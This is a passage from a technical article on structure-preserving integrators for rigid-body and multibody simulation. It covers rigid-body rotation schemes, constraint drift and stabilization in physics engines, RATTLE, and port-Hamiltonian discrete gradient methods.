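$$\omega_{k+1} = \omega_{k+1/2} + \tfrac h2I^{-1}\bigl[I\omega_{k+1}\times\omega_{k+1} + \tau(Q_{k+1})\bigr].$$

Lie–Verlet evaluates the gyroscopic torque at the middle velocity $\omega_{k+1/2}$ in both halves. It also adds a correction,

$$\mp\tfrac h2\,(\omega_{k+1/2}\cdot I\omega_{k+1/2})\,\omega_{k+1/2},$$

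inside the brackets, with the minus sign in the first half and the plus sign in the second. The correction comes from differentiating the Cayley map in the discrete action principle.

Each method has order 2 and solves one nonlinear equation per step. That equation does not involve $\tau$, so a complicated force field does not make it harder to solve. The test simulated a single body with moments of inertia 2, 2 and 4 in a potential field for 15,000 seconds, using steps of 0.125 and 0.25 seconds. Lie–Newmark's energy error grew in proportion to the elapsed time and to $h^2$, while Lie–Verlet's showed no drift. Replacing the Cayley map with the true exponential did not remove Lie–Newmark's drift, so the approximate rotation was not the cause. A third method, an explicit midpoint scheme that its developer had thought was symplectic, also drifted, though more slowly, even though it needs two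 nonlinear solves per step.

### The Moser–Veselov scheme

Moser and Veselov published a symplectic scheme for the free rigid body in 1991. It conserves energy and angular momentum exactly, which the Ge–Marsden theorem permits for this system. Write $y$ for the angular momentum in the body's axes, and let $D$ be the diagonal matrix whose entries satisfy $d_2+d_3 = I_1$, $d_3+d_1 = I_2$ and $d_1+d_2 = I_3$. Each step finds a rotation $R$ from

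$$R^{\mathsf T}D - DR = h\hat y_n$$

and then sets

$$y_{n+1} = Ry_n, \qquad Q_{n+1} = Q_nR^{\mathsf T}.$$

The scheme conserves the angular momentum in space, $Qy$, because $R^{\mathsf T}R$ cancels. It also conserves energy exactly. McLachlan and Zanna (2004) showed that the scheme is equivalent to RATTLE, a general symplectic method for systems with constraints.

The discrete Moser–Veselov algorithm has only order 2. In *Preprocessed Discrete Moser–Veselov algorithm for the full dynamics of the rigid body*, Hairer and Vilmart (2006) showed that the computed motion is, as a formal series, the exact motion of a body with slightly different moments of inertia. Altering the moments beforehand to compensate can raise the method to any even order. A step of order 8 takes only about 50% more computing time than the basic step. The altered versions still conserve energy and angular momentum exactly,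 but they are no longer symplectic when one includes the orientation.

### Splitting into rotations about the axes

The kick-and-drift construction also works for rotation and doesn't require solving equations. The energy of a free body is a sum of three terms, $y_1^2/2I_1 + y_2^2/2I_2 + y_3^2/2I_3$. With only the first term, the body turns about its first axis at the constant rate $y_1/I_1$, and this rotation can be computed exactly. A symmetric step rotates the body about two of the axes in turn for half a time step each, then about the third for a full time step, and then repeats the two half-step rotations in reverse order. Each of the five rotations is symplectic and conserves angular momentum, so the whole step does too. The energy fluctuates, as with Störmer–Verlet.

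Another split divides the body's motion into that of a symmetric top, which has two equal moments of inertia, and a rotation that accounts for how the body differs from the top. According to Vilmart (2013), in *Rigid body dynamics*, this split is exact when two of the body's moments are equal and works particularly well when they are close.

| Method for a free body | Energy | Size of angular momentum | Symplectic | Work per step |
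|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit Euler | Grows | Grows | No | One torque evaluation |
| Implicit Euler | Shrinks | Shrinks | No | Three-variable solve |
| Implicit midpoint | Exact | Exact | No | Three-variable solve |
| Splitting into three rotations | Fluctuates | Exact | Yes | Five rotations |
| Moser–Veselov | Exact | Exact | Yes | Three-variable solve |

Splitting requires much more computation at higher order. In Hairer and Vilmart's comparison, the order-4 version consisted of 5 basic steps and the order-6 version of 9. In *Dedicated symplectic integrators for rotation motions* (2018), Laskar and Vaillant reduced the number of stages by adjusting the coefficients to each body's moments of inertia, but they estimated that their methods outperform existing ones only for very asymmetric bodies.

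Jacobi solved the free motion exactly in 1850 with elliptic functions. These take longer to compute than sines and cosines, but the exact solution is worthwhile if a program needs only the final orientation. A planet or molecule is also subject to forces that depend on its orientation, so the program has to apply them at every step. Each step consists of a half-kick from the outside torque, a free rotation by any of these methods, and another half-kick. The kicks introduce their own error, so a very accurate free rotation helps mainly when the outside torques are weak.

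### How physics engines handle the gyroscopic term

Games often need only plausible motion, and the simplest way to prevent the energy gain is to leave out the gyroscopic torque. Catto (2015), in *Numerical Methods*, a talk for game developers, reports that many engines do this and that he had done so himself for years. A body without outside torque then keeps a constant $\omega$ and exactly the right energy, but its angular momentum is wrong. In the numerical example, $L$ makes an angle of 22 degrees with $\omega$ and circles around it as the body turns, although nothing exerts a torque. The simulation also loses the Dzhanibekov effect, the tumbling of a real body spun about its intermediate axis. In the game *Diablo 3*, a creature's long staff spun too much.

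Catto's alternative is implicit Euler for the gyroscopic torque alone. The program works in the body's axes, where $I$ is constant, and applies a single Newton correction:

$$\bigl[I + h(\hat\omega I - \widehat{I\omega})\bigr](\omega'-\omega) = -h\,\omega\times I\omega.$$

This takes one $3\times3$ linear solve per body. In the example, it loses 0.55% of the energy in one step, almost as much as the explicit step gains. The tumbling returns but gradually dies down.

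Other engines made similar changes. ODE, an open-source engine, computed the torque explicitly by default, which made any rotating body with unequal principal moments gain energy, according to a patch on SourceForge. The patch computes the torque implicitly, which is slower but makes it usable for freely rotating bodies. Bullet has computed the torque implicitly in the body's axes by default since version 2.83. It still includes the explicit function, with a comment in the code that it is "best avoided, it gains energy". PhysX lets users choose whether to include the torque. *NVIDIA's Rigid Body Dynamics* explains that leaving it out improves speed and stability, but recommends including it in simulations that need high accuracy, such as those with flywheels.

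MuJoCo always includes the gyroscopic torque, but handles it differently depending on the integrator. The recommended one, `implicitfast`, uses derivatives of the forces to estimate their values at the new velocity. It originally left out the derivatives of the gyroscopic and related forces because they are slow to compute and make the matrix asymmetric, which rules out a faster solver. According to MuJoCo's older documentation, this made an ellipsoid rolling down a slope quickly diverge under `implicitfast`, while the slower `implicit` integrator, which includes those derivatives, remained stable.

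The developers then tried the implicit midpoint rule for free bodies but later replaced it with the missing derivatives, according to MuJoCo's change log. In the 2026 version, `implicitfast` first solves for the whole system without these derivatives, then solves again for each free body using a separate $6\times6$ matrix. The ellipsoid now rolls properly, though its simulation still diverges under the older Euler option.

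According to the current MuJoCo manual, a free body's kinetic energy no longer increases unless a force acts on it, and steady spins about a principal axis persist almost unchanged. However, tumbling motion is mildly damped, at a rate that scales as $(h|\omega|)^2$ per step, as the implicit Euler formula predicts. The body in the example, which tumbles about once a second, initially loses about 1.5% of its energy per second with 2-millisecond steps. Halving the step halves this rate. For long simulations of tumbling bodies that must conserve energy, the manual recommends RK4.

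The correction covers only free bodies with no jointed parts attached. For linked bodies, `implicitfast` still omits these derivatives, so a fast multi-link pendulum needs `implicit` or RK4.

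## Joints that drift apart, and the corrections that hold them together

A joint requires two bodies to keep a fixed distance, angle or point of contact. In constraint drift, errors from each time step gradually violate that condition. This happens when a program gives each body its own position and orientation and treats the joints as extra equations that those coordinates must satisfy.

### A pendulum whose rod grows

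Let $q$ be the position of a pendulum's bob in ordinary $x$ and $y$ coordinates, measured from the pivot. A rigid rod of length $L$ imposes the constraint

$$g(q) = |q|^2 - L^2 = 0.$$

This equation does not contain the force in the rod, which the program needs for the next step. Differentiating twice brings in the acceleration $a$:

$$\dot g = 2\,q\cdot v, \qquad \ddot g = 2\,(|v|^2 + q\cdot a).$$

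Setting $\ddot g = 0$ determines the component of $a$ along the rod, and therefore the rod's force. But its solutions are $g(t) = g_0 + \dot g_0 t$, so a position error persists and a velocity error makes it grow, as *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) points out. Each step adds new errors of both kinds, and nothing removes them.

With semi-implicit Euler, the drift can be calculated exactly. If the bob starts from rest, its new velocity $v'$ is always perpendicular to the old rod, so it moves along the tangent instead of around the circle. By Pythagoras,

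$$|q'|^2 = |q|^2 + h^2|v'|^2.$$

The rod gets longer at every step. For a 1-metre pendulum released from the horizontal, the squared speed averages about 9 m²/s² over a swing, so the rod initially grows by about 4.5 cm per second with $h = 0.01$ s and about 4.5 mm per second with $h = 0.001$ s. Higher-order methods drift more slowly, but they also do nothing to correct the drift. If the velocity errors of a method of order $r$ all have the same sign, $\dot g$ grows like $h^r t$ and $g$ like $h^r t^2$.

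Drift also affects the energy. A real rod does no work because its force is perpendicular to the bob's velocity. Once the simulated bob has some velocity along the rod, the rod's force does work on it.

### Baumgarte's spring and damper

In 1972, according to *Differential-Algebraic Equations and Beyond* (2018), Baumgarte proposed combining the original constraint with its derivatives. The program replaces $\ddot g = 0$ with

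$$\ddot g + 2\alpha\dot g + \beta^2 g = 0,$$

whose solutions decay to zero. To see what this does mechanically, write $e = |q| - L$ for a small stretch of the rod. Then $g \approx 2Le$, and the new terms add a force

$$-m\,(\beta^2 e + 2\alpha\dot e)$$

along the rod. This is an artificial spring of stiffness $m\beta^2$ with a damper of strength $2m\alpha$. With $\alpha = \beta$, the error dies away without oscillating, and *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* suggests this as a starting choice.

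The artificial force is zero while the constraint holds. But if an integration error stretches the rod by $e$, the spring holds energy $\tfrac12 m\beta^2e^2$ that no modelled source supplied. The spring does positive work as it pulls the bob back, while the damper removes energy. The rod's ordinary force also does work, because the rod shortens under tension. Suppose the bob circles the pivot without gravity and the rod is 1% too long. Pulling the bob in leaves its angular momentum unchanged, so its kinetic energy rises by 2%. If the rod is too short, the correction lowers the energy instead.

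Large values of $\alpha$ and $\beta$ correct errors quickly, but they add a very fast motion that the integrator has to follow. *Control and Simulation of Motion of Constrained Multibody Systems* (2022) notes that this tends to slow the simulation down. Tying both parameters to $1/h$ makes the correction as fast as the step allows, but can also make it unstable. With semi-implicit Euler and $\alpha = \beta = 1/h$, a small error eventually grows by a factor of about 1.6 per step and alternates in sign. Equal values are stable only below about $0.83/h$. Setting $\alpha = 1/(2h)$ and $\beta = 1/h$ instead removes a small error in a single step.

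### The error-reduction parameter in game engines

Many game engines work with velocities instead of accelerations. At each step, they look for impulses that give a velocity satisfying

$$\dot g = -\frac{\rho}{h}\,g,$$

and then move the bodies with it. To first order, this removes a fraction $\rho$ of the error in one step. ODE calls $\rho$ the error reduction parameter, or ERP. In terms of the stretch, the new velocity along the rod is $-\rho e/h$, whatever the old one was. A semi-implicit step with Baumgarte's equation gives the same result if $\alpha = 1/(2h)$ and $\beta = \sqrt\rho/h$, so the ERP is Baumgarte stabilization with parameters tied to the step.

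ODE's *Manual* recommends values from 0.1 to 0.8, with 0.2 as the default, and warns that even $\rho = 1$ leaves some error because of internal approximations. The pendulum has one such approximation. Moving along a straight line for a whole step gives

$$g_{n+1} = (1-\rho)\,g_n + h^2|v_{n+1}|^2,$$

so at a steady speed the error settles at $h^2|v|^2/\rho$. At the bottom of the 1-metre pendulum's swing, with $h = 0.01$ s, the rod is about 5 mm too long for $\rho = 0.2$ and 1 mm too long for $\rho = 1$. With $\rho = 0$, the growing rod from before returns.

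ODE also has a softness parameter, constraint force mixing (CFM), which lets a joint give way in proportion to the force on it. Together, the two parameters reproduce a spring of stiffness $k_p$ and a damper of strength $k_d$, stepped with implicit Euler, if

$$\mathrm{ERP} = \frac{hk_p}{hk_p+k_d}, \qquad \mathrm{CFM} = \frac{1}{hk_p+k_d}.$$

Solving for the stiffness gives $k_p = \mathrm{ERP}/(h\,\mathrm{CFM})$. Halving the time step without changing the parameters therefore doubles the stiffness of every soft joint.

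### Energy from pushing overlapping bodies apart

Engines use the same correction for bodies that overlap, but a contact can only push. A joint that has pulled its parts together at some speed also stops them, whereas two separating bodies keep their speed. For a body of mass $m$ resting with an overlap $e$, the correction can leave a kinetic energy of

$$\frac m2\left(\frac{\rho e}{h}\right)^2.$$

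With an overlap of 1 cm and $\rho = 0.2$, the correcting speed at 60 steps per second is 0.12 m/s, which gravity cancels within one step. At 1,000 steps per second, it is 2 m/s, and the body jumps about 20 cm into the air. The smaller step makes this error worse because the correcting speed is set to remove the same share of the overlap in less time. ODE lets users cap this speed to prevent such jumps, but by default there is no limit.

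In notes on solvers for the game engine Box2D (2024), Catto describes several remedies:

- **Position-only correction.** The program solves for velocities without any correction, then moves overlapping bodies apart with temporary velocities that it discards. This adds no kinetic energy. Lifting a body out of the floor still raises its potential energy, but for the 1 cm overlap this comes to about 0.1 joules per kilogram, compared with 2 joules for the jump.
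- **Soft constraints.** The user sets the artificial spring's frequency and damping directly. With a frequency of 5 Hz and critical damping, Catto's formula gives a target speed of 0.12 m/s at 60 steps per second and only 0.15 m/s at 1,000.
- **Relaxation.** The program moves the bodies with the corrected velocities, then solves the constraints again without the correction and keeps those velocities for the next step. Catto finds this expensive but says it improves the simulation dramatically.

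PhysX uses a split impulse, which works like relaxation. NVIDIA's *Rigid Body Dynamics* calls the passes that include the correction "position iterations" and those that omit it "velocity iterations". With too few iterations, some of the correcting force still remains in the reported contact forces, according to a reply in the NVIDIA developer forum thread *How are penetration forces calculated in PhysX 4 and 5*. The reply gives the correction factor as a fixed 0.8 in PhysX 4 and an adaptive value in PhysX 5.

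PhysX's temporal Gauss–Seidel solver (TGS) divides each step into substeps and moves the bodies after each one, so the next substep uses updated positions. NVIDIA's documentation is inconsistent about how TGS affects energy. An older guide, quoted by AndrePatri in *Differences between PGS ad TGS solvers*, says that TGS minimizes the energy introduced by correcting penetrations, depending on how well the solver converges. But NVIDIA's *PxSolverType* warns that TGS "can introduce more energy to correct joint and contact errors".

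Both claims may be true in different situations. Shorter substeps produce smaller errors, since the pendulum's error shrinks as $h^2$. But if the engine removes the same fraction of an existing overlap in a shorter time, it pushes the bodies apart faster. *Rigid Body Dynamics* says that TGS often needs no velocity iterations unless a scene starts with large geometric errors. *Rigidbody collisions are erratic when using the Temporal Gauss Seidel Physics solver*, a bug report for the Unity game engine, describes cubes flying explosively off a plane with TGS. Unity marked the report "Won't Fix", and it does not establish the cause.

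### SHAKE and RATTLE

A program can choose the rod's force so that the next position satisfies the constraint, instead of correcting the drift afterwards. SHAKE, which Ryckaert, Ciccotti and Berendsen introduced in 1977 for simulating molecules, adds this force to Störmer–Verlet. In 1983, Andersen's RATTLE added a condition on the velocity. One RATTLE step for a bob of unit mass with gravitational acceleration $G$ works as follows.

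1. **Kick.** Apply half a step of gravity and an unknown impulse along the rod: $p_{n+1/2} = p_n + \tfrac h2G - \lambda q_n$.
2. **Drift and solve.** Move the bob to $q_{n+1} = q_n + h\,p_{n+1/2}$, choosing $\lambda$ so that $|q_{n+1}| = L$. This is a quadratic equation, and the program takes the smaller root.
3. **Kick and project.** Set $p_{n+1} = p_{n+1/2} + \tfrac h2G - \mu q_{n+1}$, choosing $\mu$ so that $q_{n+1}\cdot p_{n+1} = 0$. The bob then has no velocity along the rod.

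The unknowns $\lambda$ and $\mu$ are called Lagrange multipliers. A mechanism with many joints has one multiplier for each condition, and the program solves for them together by iteration. SHAKE computes the same positions but leaves out the velocity condition and estimates the momentum from the previous and next positions. The positions agree because $\mu$ changes the momentum only along $q_{n+1}$. The next step's $\lambda$ acts in the same direction, so it compensates for the missing $\mu$.

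The solve needs a small enough step. For a bob circling without gravity, the quadratic has no solution if $h|v| > L$.

RATTLE is symplectic on the constraint surface, the set of states that satisfy both the position and velocity conditions. Gravity kicks and drifts are symplectic, so only the rod's impulses need checking. Take two small displacements, $\delta_1$ and $\delta_2$, from one run to neighbouring runs. They span the signed area

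$$\delta_1q\cdot\delta_2p - \delta_2q\cdot\delta_1p.$$

An impulse $-\lambda q$ changes this area by

$$-\lambda\,(\delta_1q\cdot\delta_2q - \delta_2q\cdot\delta_1q) - (q\cdot\delta_1q)\,\delta_2\lambda + (q\cdot\delta_2q)\,\delta_1\lambda.$$

The bracket after the first $\lambda$ is zero. The other terms vanish because neighbouring positions on the circle differ only along the tangent, so $q\cdot\delta q = 0$. This holds however $\lambda$ varies between runs, as long as each impulse acts at a point on the circle and along the constraint's gradient there. RATTLE's two impulses act at $q_n$ and $q_{n+1}$, which both lie on the circle.

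Reich (1994) proved in *Momentum conserving symplectic integrators* that such methods also conserve the momentum associated with a rotational symmetry shared by the energy and the constraint. In *Geometric numerical integration illustrated by the Störmer–Verlet method*, Hairer, Lubich and Wanner tested RATTLE on a planet-like orbit confined to a sphere. With a large step of 0.07, the orbit slowly turned, as it does with symplectic methods in ordinary space, but the energy error stayed below 0.114 over very long times.

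### Why projecting after the step is different

A simpler remedy is to project the state onto the constraint surface after an ordinary step, as some methods do with the energy surface. This removes the drift, but it is generally not symplectic, because it moves the position without changing the momentum to match.

The bob circling without gravity shows the effect. Take a semi-implicit Euler step with the rod force from $\ddot g = 0$, scale the position back to length $L$, and remove the velocity along the rod. The kinetic energy changes by a factor of

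$$\frac{1}{1-x^2+x^4}, \qquad x = \frac{h|v|}{L}.$$

At $x = 0.1$, or about 63 steps per turn, the energy grows by 1% per step and areas on the constraint surface by about 1.5%, even though the rod keeps exactly the right length. RATTLE keeps the speed exact on this problem because its impulses point at the pivot and so do not change the angular momentum. A more accurate underlying step would reduce the projection's energy error but would not, in general, eliminate it.

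Projection can also take a lot of computing time. *On the simulation of multibody systems with holonomic constraints* reports that it took up to 90% of the total in some simulations.

The implicit midpoint rule can hold the rod's length without a separate projection. Latussek, Kinon and Betsch (2026), in *Port-Hamiltonian multibody dynamics*, impose the velocity condition at the midpoint, $\bar q\cdot\bar v = 0$, where bars denote averages over the step. For the pendulum,

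$$|q'|^2 - |q|^2 = 2\,\bar q\cdot(q'-q) = 2h\,\bar q\cdot\bar v = 0.$$

The same argument applies to any constraint that is at most quadratic, which includes common joints if the program describes each body's orientation by the directions of its axes. In a test of two joined cylinders in free flight, the position constraints held to numerical precision, but the velocity constraints at the ends of the steps did not.

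Enforcing both the position and velocity constraints requires more multipliers. Gear, Gupta and Leimkuhler proposed this in 1985, and *Differential-Algebraic Equations and Beyond* calls their formulation, known as GGL, still the state of the art in multibody dynamics. The original version does not preserve Hamiltonian structure, so Latussek and colleagues use a modified version that does.

### Measured drift and energy error

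In *Variational Integrators and Graph-Based Solvers for Multibody Dynamics in Maximal Coordinates* (2023), Brüdigam, Sosnowski and colleagues compared several of these approaches. They gave every body its own coordinates and built a first-order variational integrator in which the next positions must satisfy the joint conditions.

| Test | Variational integrator | Comparison method |
|---|---|---|
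| Three-link closed loop, $h = 0.01$ s | No constraint drift | RK4 for rotations, without stabilization: links drift apart |
| Double four-bar linkage, $h = 0.01$ s | Bounded energy error, very small constraint error | Variational GGL: growing energy error, even smaller constraint error |
| Double four-bar linkage, $h = 0.001$ s | Almost the same as GGL | Almost the same as the variational integrator |

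In the three-link test, a fourth-order method drifted while a first-order method did not. The comparison did not include RK4 with Baumgarte stabilization, so it does not show how much a correction would have helped. The linkage is a hard case because its bars periodically line up, and the constraints then no longer determine the motion uniquely. In that case, the method with the smaller constraint error had the larger energy error and followed an increasingly wrong path.

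### Joint angles instead of constraints

A pendulum described by its angle cannot have the wrong rod length. Similarly, if a program stores only the joint angles of a tree-shaped mechanism, one whose links branch out without forming a closed loop, and computes each link's position from them, no joint can come apart. Such joint angles are called reduced or minimal coordinates, whereas maximal coordinates describe every body separately.

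The disadvantage of using joint angles as coordinates is that the inertia depends on them, as with the robot arm, so a symplectic step generally has to be implicit. For a double pendulum with two 1-kilogram masses on two 1-metre rods, the moment of inertia about the pivot is 5 kg m² when outstretched and 1 kg m² when fully folded. In maximal coordinates, the translational masses are constant, but there are more unknowns and the program has to solve for the joint forces.

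Simulation in maximal coordinates need not be slow if the solver exploits the pattern of connections between links. On open chains, Brüdigam and colleagues' simulator with such a solver took about as long as a minimal-coordinate simulator, which was faster for hinges and slower for ball joints. At tight solver tolerances, two variational integrators in minimal coordinates failed as the chains grew longer, while the maximal-coordinate method succeeded.

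Closed loops make joint angles much less useful. A four-bar linkage has four hinges but only one independent motion, so its angles cannot vary freely. A program can cut the loop at one hinge and describe the rest as a tree, but it must then enforce the cut hinge as a constraint, and that hinge can drift apart. NVIDIA's *Known Physics Limitations* reports that loops closed in this way can make PhysX unstable, and suggests smaller time steps or more solver iterations. Brüdigam and colleagues found that the minimal-coordinate simulator failed on chains of more than one four-link loop, even with smaller time steps. MuJoCo completed the simulation, but with its default settings the loop constraints heavily damped the motion.

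## Port-Hamiltonian models and an exact discrete power balance

For a machine with motors and friction, an integrator should preserve the power balance between stored, supplied and dissipated energy. Energy can flow through the machine even when the stored energy is constant. Suppose a motor pushes a mass on a spring with a force $F\cos\omega t$ at the natural frequency, and a damper of strength $c$ resists the motion. Once the motion settles, the stored energy is exactly constant, but the motor still supplies an average power of $F^2/2c$ and the damper removes the same amount.

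### Storage, loss and supply in one equation

A port-Hamiltonian model writes the equations of motion in a form that makes the power balance easy to read off:

$$\dot x = (J-R)\nabla H(x) + Bu, \qquad y = B^{\mathsf T}\nabla H(x).$$

Here $x$ is the state and $H$ is the stored energy. The vector $u$ lists the inputs, such as motor forces, and the matrix $B$ determines where they act. The vector $y$ lists the matching outputs. For a force, the output is the velocity of the point where it acts. An input and its output form a port, and their product is the power entering through that port.

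As in Hamilton's equations, the matrix $J$ is antisymmetric ($a\cdot Ja = 0$), so it moves energy between stores, for example from a spring to a mass, without changing the total. The symmetric matrix $R$ describes friction and other losses, and satisfies $a\cdot Ra \ge 0$ for every vector $a$. By the chain rule,

$$\frac{dH}{dt} = \nabla H\cdot\dot x = -\nabla H\cdot R\,\nabla H + y\cdot u.$$

If the stored energy is never negative, the energy drawn out through the ports can never exceed what the system stored at the start plus what it has received through them since. This property is called passivity.

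For the mass on a spring with a damper and a motor, the state is $(q,p)$, the energy is $p^2/2m + kq^2/2$, and

$$J = \begin{pmatrix}0&1\\-1&0\end{pmatrix},\qquad R = \begin{pmatrix}0&0\\0&c\end{pmatrix},\qquad B = \begin{pmatrix}0\\1\end{pmatrix}.$$

Since $\nabla H = (kq, v)$, the model becomes $\dot q = v$ and $\dot p = -kq - cv + u$. The output is the velocity $v$, and the power balance is $dH/dt = uv - cv^2$.

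### The same account over a finite step

To discretize the model, replace the gradient with a discrete gradient $\overline\nabla H$, the two-point substitute that makes energy differences exact:

$$x'-x = h\,(J-R)\,\overline\nabla H + hB\bar u, \qquad \bar y = B^{\mathsf T}\,\overline\nabla H.$$

The input $\bar u$ is a single value for the whole step. Taking the dot product with $\overline\nabla H$ gives

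$$H(x')-H(x) = h\,\bar y\cdot\bar u - h\,\overline\nabla H\cdot R\,\overline\nabla H.$$

The loss is never negative, and the equation holds at any step size for which the program can solve for $x'$. $J$, $R$ and $B$ may depend on the state, as long as the values used in the step keep $J$ antisymmetric and the loss non-negative.

The output in this balance is the average velocity over the step, which matters if a reward function penalizes a robot for the energy it uses. When a motor pushes a mass from rest, multiplying the force by the velocity at the start of the first step gives zero work, while using the velocity at the end gives twice the true work. Using the average gives force times distance, which is the energy the mass receives.

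For a linear spring, the method is the implicit midpoint rule. For a spring with potential energy $q^4/4$, the midpoint rule breaks the balance. With a unit mass and $\bar v = (q'-q)/h$, its energy change is

$$H'-H = h\,(\bar u\bar v - c\,\bar v^2) + \tfrac14\,\bar q\,(q'-q)^3,$$

where $\bar q$ is the average position. The last term has no physical source. It adds energy as the mass moves outward and removes energy as it returns. Suppose the motor is off, $c = 0.05$ and $h = 0.5$, and the mass starts at $q = 1$ with velocity 1.5, so its energy is 1.375.

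| | Energy after the step | Energy change | Loss in the damper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Implicit midpoint | 1.389 | +0.014 | 0.025 |
| Discrete gradient | 1.351 | −0.024 | 0.024 |
| Exact motion | 1.346 | −0.029 | 0.029 |

Under the midpoint rule, an unpowered, damped mass gains energy. The discrete gradient prevents this, but the simulated damper removes about a sixth less energy than the real one would. The power balance can therefore hold exactly even when its individual terms are inaccurate.

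### Collocation and quadrature

Discrete gradient methods usually have order 2. Collocation gives higher orders by approximating the state over a step with a polynomial of degree $s$ that satisfies the equations of motion at $s$ chosen instants. Kotyczka and Lefèvre (2018), in *Discrete-time port-Hamiltonian systems*, used collocation to define the energy supplied through a port over a step and compared it with the change in stored energy.

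The two agree exactly if the energy is quadratic and the instants are the Gauss–Legendre points. These are the points at which a weighted sum of $s$ values gives the exact integral of any polynomial of degree up to $2s-1$. The change in stored energy is the integral of $\nabla H\cdot\dot x$. For a quadratic energy, $\nabla H$ has degree $s$ along the step and $\dot x$ has degree $s-1$, so the sum is exact:

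$$H(x')-H(x) = h\sum_{i=1}^s b_i\,\bigl(y_i\cdot u_i - \text{loss}_i\bigr),$$

where the $b_i$ are the positive weights. The equations of motion hold at each of these points, so each term is the true power balance there. With $s = 1$ this is the midpoint rule again. For the quartic spring, the integrand has degree $4s-1$ and the sum misses part of it.

According to Kotyczka and Lefèvre, no other collocation method has this exact balance for quadratic energies. Another family, the Lobatto pairs, uses instants that include both ends of the step. For the three-stage pair, which has order 4, Kotyczka and Lefèvre proved that the mismatch in the balance per step is of order $h^5$, so it shrinks as fast as the method's other errors.

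Both families were tested on a frictionless oscillator that receives a push lasting two time units. With one, two and three Gauss–Legendre points, the error in the total energy fell with the step size at orders 2, 4 and 6. The stored and supplied energies agreed at every step size, but both differed from the true value. With the Lobatto pairs, the stored and supplied energies differed slightly, and adding damping made the gap clearly visible.

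Petrov–Galerkin methods can achieve high order and an exact power balance for energies that are not quadratic. They also approximate the state by a polynomial, but require the equations to hold in weighted averages over the step instead of at chosen instants. A common construction replaces $\nabla H$ with its best approximation by a polynomial of degree $s-1$. Since $\dot x$ also has degree $s-1$, this does not change the integral of $\nabla H\cdot\dot x$ over the step, which equals the change in energy. With $s = 1$ and constant matrices, the result is the average vector field method. In *Energy-consistent Petrov–Galerkin time discretization of port-Hamiltonian systems*, Giesselmann, Karsai and Tscherpel (2025) developed a high-order scheme for a general class of nonlinear systems and confirmed its energy behaviour in numerical experiments.

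The program still has to calculate the averages. For the quartic spring with $s = 1$, two Gauss–Legendre points give them exactly. If the energy contains a sine or an exponential, numerical integration generally leaves an error, and the power balance holds only up to that error. *Discrete gradient methods for port-Hamiltonian differential-algebraic equations* warns that poor integration can make these methods lose both their conservation properties and their order, and that the integration takes extra computation. Gonzalez's discrete gradient avoids this integration because it needs only the energy at the two ends of the step and its gradient at the midpoint.

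### Joining systems without creating energy

At a joint, two bodies $A$ and $B$ have the same velocity and exert opposite forces on each other, so $y_A = y_B$ and $u_A = -u_B$. The power entering one body through the joint equals the power leaving the other:

$$y_A\cdot u_A + y_B\cdot u_B = 0.$$

*Structure-preserving discretization for port-Hamiltonian descriptor systems* (Mehrmann and Morandin, 2019) shows that two port-Hamiltonian systems with linearly related ports form another port-Hamiltonian system, whose energy is the sum of their energies. An engineer can therefore build a large model from parts, including electrical and hydraulic ones, and still have a power balance for the whole model.

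The cancellation also holds over a time step if both bodies use the same force and the same average velocity at the joint. Latussek and colleagues proved that, with the midpoint rule for every body, joining the bodies before discretizing them gives the same result as joining them afterward. But the program has to solve for all the connected bodies together.

Stepping them separately can create energy at the connection, even if each part has an exact balance of its own. Treat the mass and the spring as two subsystems that exchange values only at the start of each step. The mass feels the old spring force $-kq$ for the whole step, while the spring stretches at the old velocity $v$. Each subsystem's energy changes by exactly the work done at its own port, but the two amounts of work do not cancel. Their sum is

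$$hk\,(\bar q\,v - q\,\bar v) = h^2\omega^2 H.$$

The combined step is explicit Euler, and this is its energy gain. If the mass takes its step first and the spring then uses the mass's new velocity, the combined step is semi-implicit Euler, and the errors at the connection largely cancel over an oscillation.

A digital controller that holds its output between samples has a similar effect. Suppose it imitates a spring by measuring the position $q$ and applying the force $-kq$ for a sampling time $T$, during which the body moves a distance $d$. The controller does work $-kqd$, whereas a real spring would do $-kqd - \tfrac12kd^2$. It therefore supplies $\tfrac12kd^2$ too much in every interval, whichever way the body moves. A physical damper of strength $c$ removes at least $cd^2/T$ in the same time, which covers the surplus if

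$$c \ge \frac{kT}{2}.$$

For a stiffness of 10,000 N/m and a sampling time of one millisecond, this requires 5 N·s/m of damping. The surplus energy also occurs on real robots, so a simulator should reproduce it. With a discrete gradient step for the body, it appears in the balance as energy supplied by the controller, separate from any integration error.

### Rigid bars, linkages and other supply rates

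Rigid joints add algebraic constraints to the equations of motion. *Discrete gradient methods for port-Hamiltonian differential-algebraic equations* treats a constraint $g(q) = 0$ in the same way as the energy. It uses a matrix $\overline Dg$ that satisfies $\overline Dg\,(q'-q) = g(q')-g(q)$ exactly, and requires $\overline Dg\,\bar v = 0$. The bars then keep their lengths, and the constraint forces $-\overline Dg^{\mathsf T}\lambda$ do no work because they are perpendicular to $\bar v$.

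The test system consisted of four masses, two rigid bars, two nonlinear springs and a damper. Over 10 seconds with a step of 0.01 s, the discrete gradient method reduced the stored energy at each step by exactly the amount the damper removed, apart from rounding and solver error. The midpoint rule did not, and at larger steps it sometimes increased the total energy. The discrete gradient method gave physically sensible results with steps of up to 0.25 s, but neither solver converged at 0.4 s or above. The power balance also allows for motor inputs, which were not tested because the system had no motor.

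Latussek and colleagues instead use the midpoint rule, so their balance is exact only if the energy is at most quadratic. They use the directions of each body's axes as coordinates, which keeps the mass matrix constant and the kinetic energy quadratic. Uniform gravity adds only a linear term, so the balance stays exact, but it would not with a general nonlinear spring.

In one test, a closed loop of four bars was pushed for one second and then left to fold and unfold freely. With a step of 0.1 s, the energy stayed constant after the push, apart from rounding, until the simulation ended at 10 s. A harder case was a slider-crank, in which a rotating crank drives a sliding block. With a step of 0.01 s, the block's velocity developed small false oscillations despite the exact energy balance, and at 0.02 s these grew until the solver failed. Enforcing the joint conditions on velocities as well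 as positions removed the oscillations at both step sizes.

Passivity limits the energy a system can give out, but engineers also use other limits. A controller designer may want to show, for instance, that an output signal is never larger overall than the input. Karsai and Schulze (2026), in *A discrete gradient scheme for preserving QSR-dissipativity*, cover many such cases by replacing the supplied power $y\cdot u$ with a general quadratic supply rate,

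$$s(u,y) = y\cdot Qy + 2\,y\cdot Su + u\cdot\mathcal R u.$$

The property is named after the matrices $Q$, $S$ and $\mathcal R$. Here $\mathcal R$ is unrelated to the loss matrix. Passivity is the case $Q = \mathcal R = 0$ and $S = \tfrac12I$. For the signal limit, $s = |u|^2-|y|^2$.

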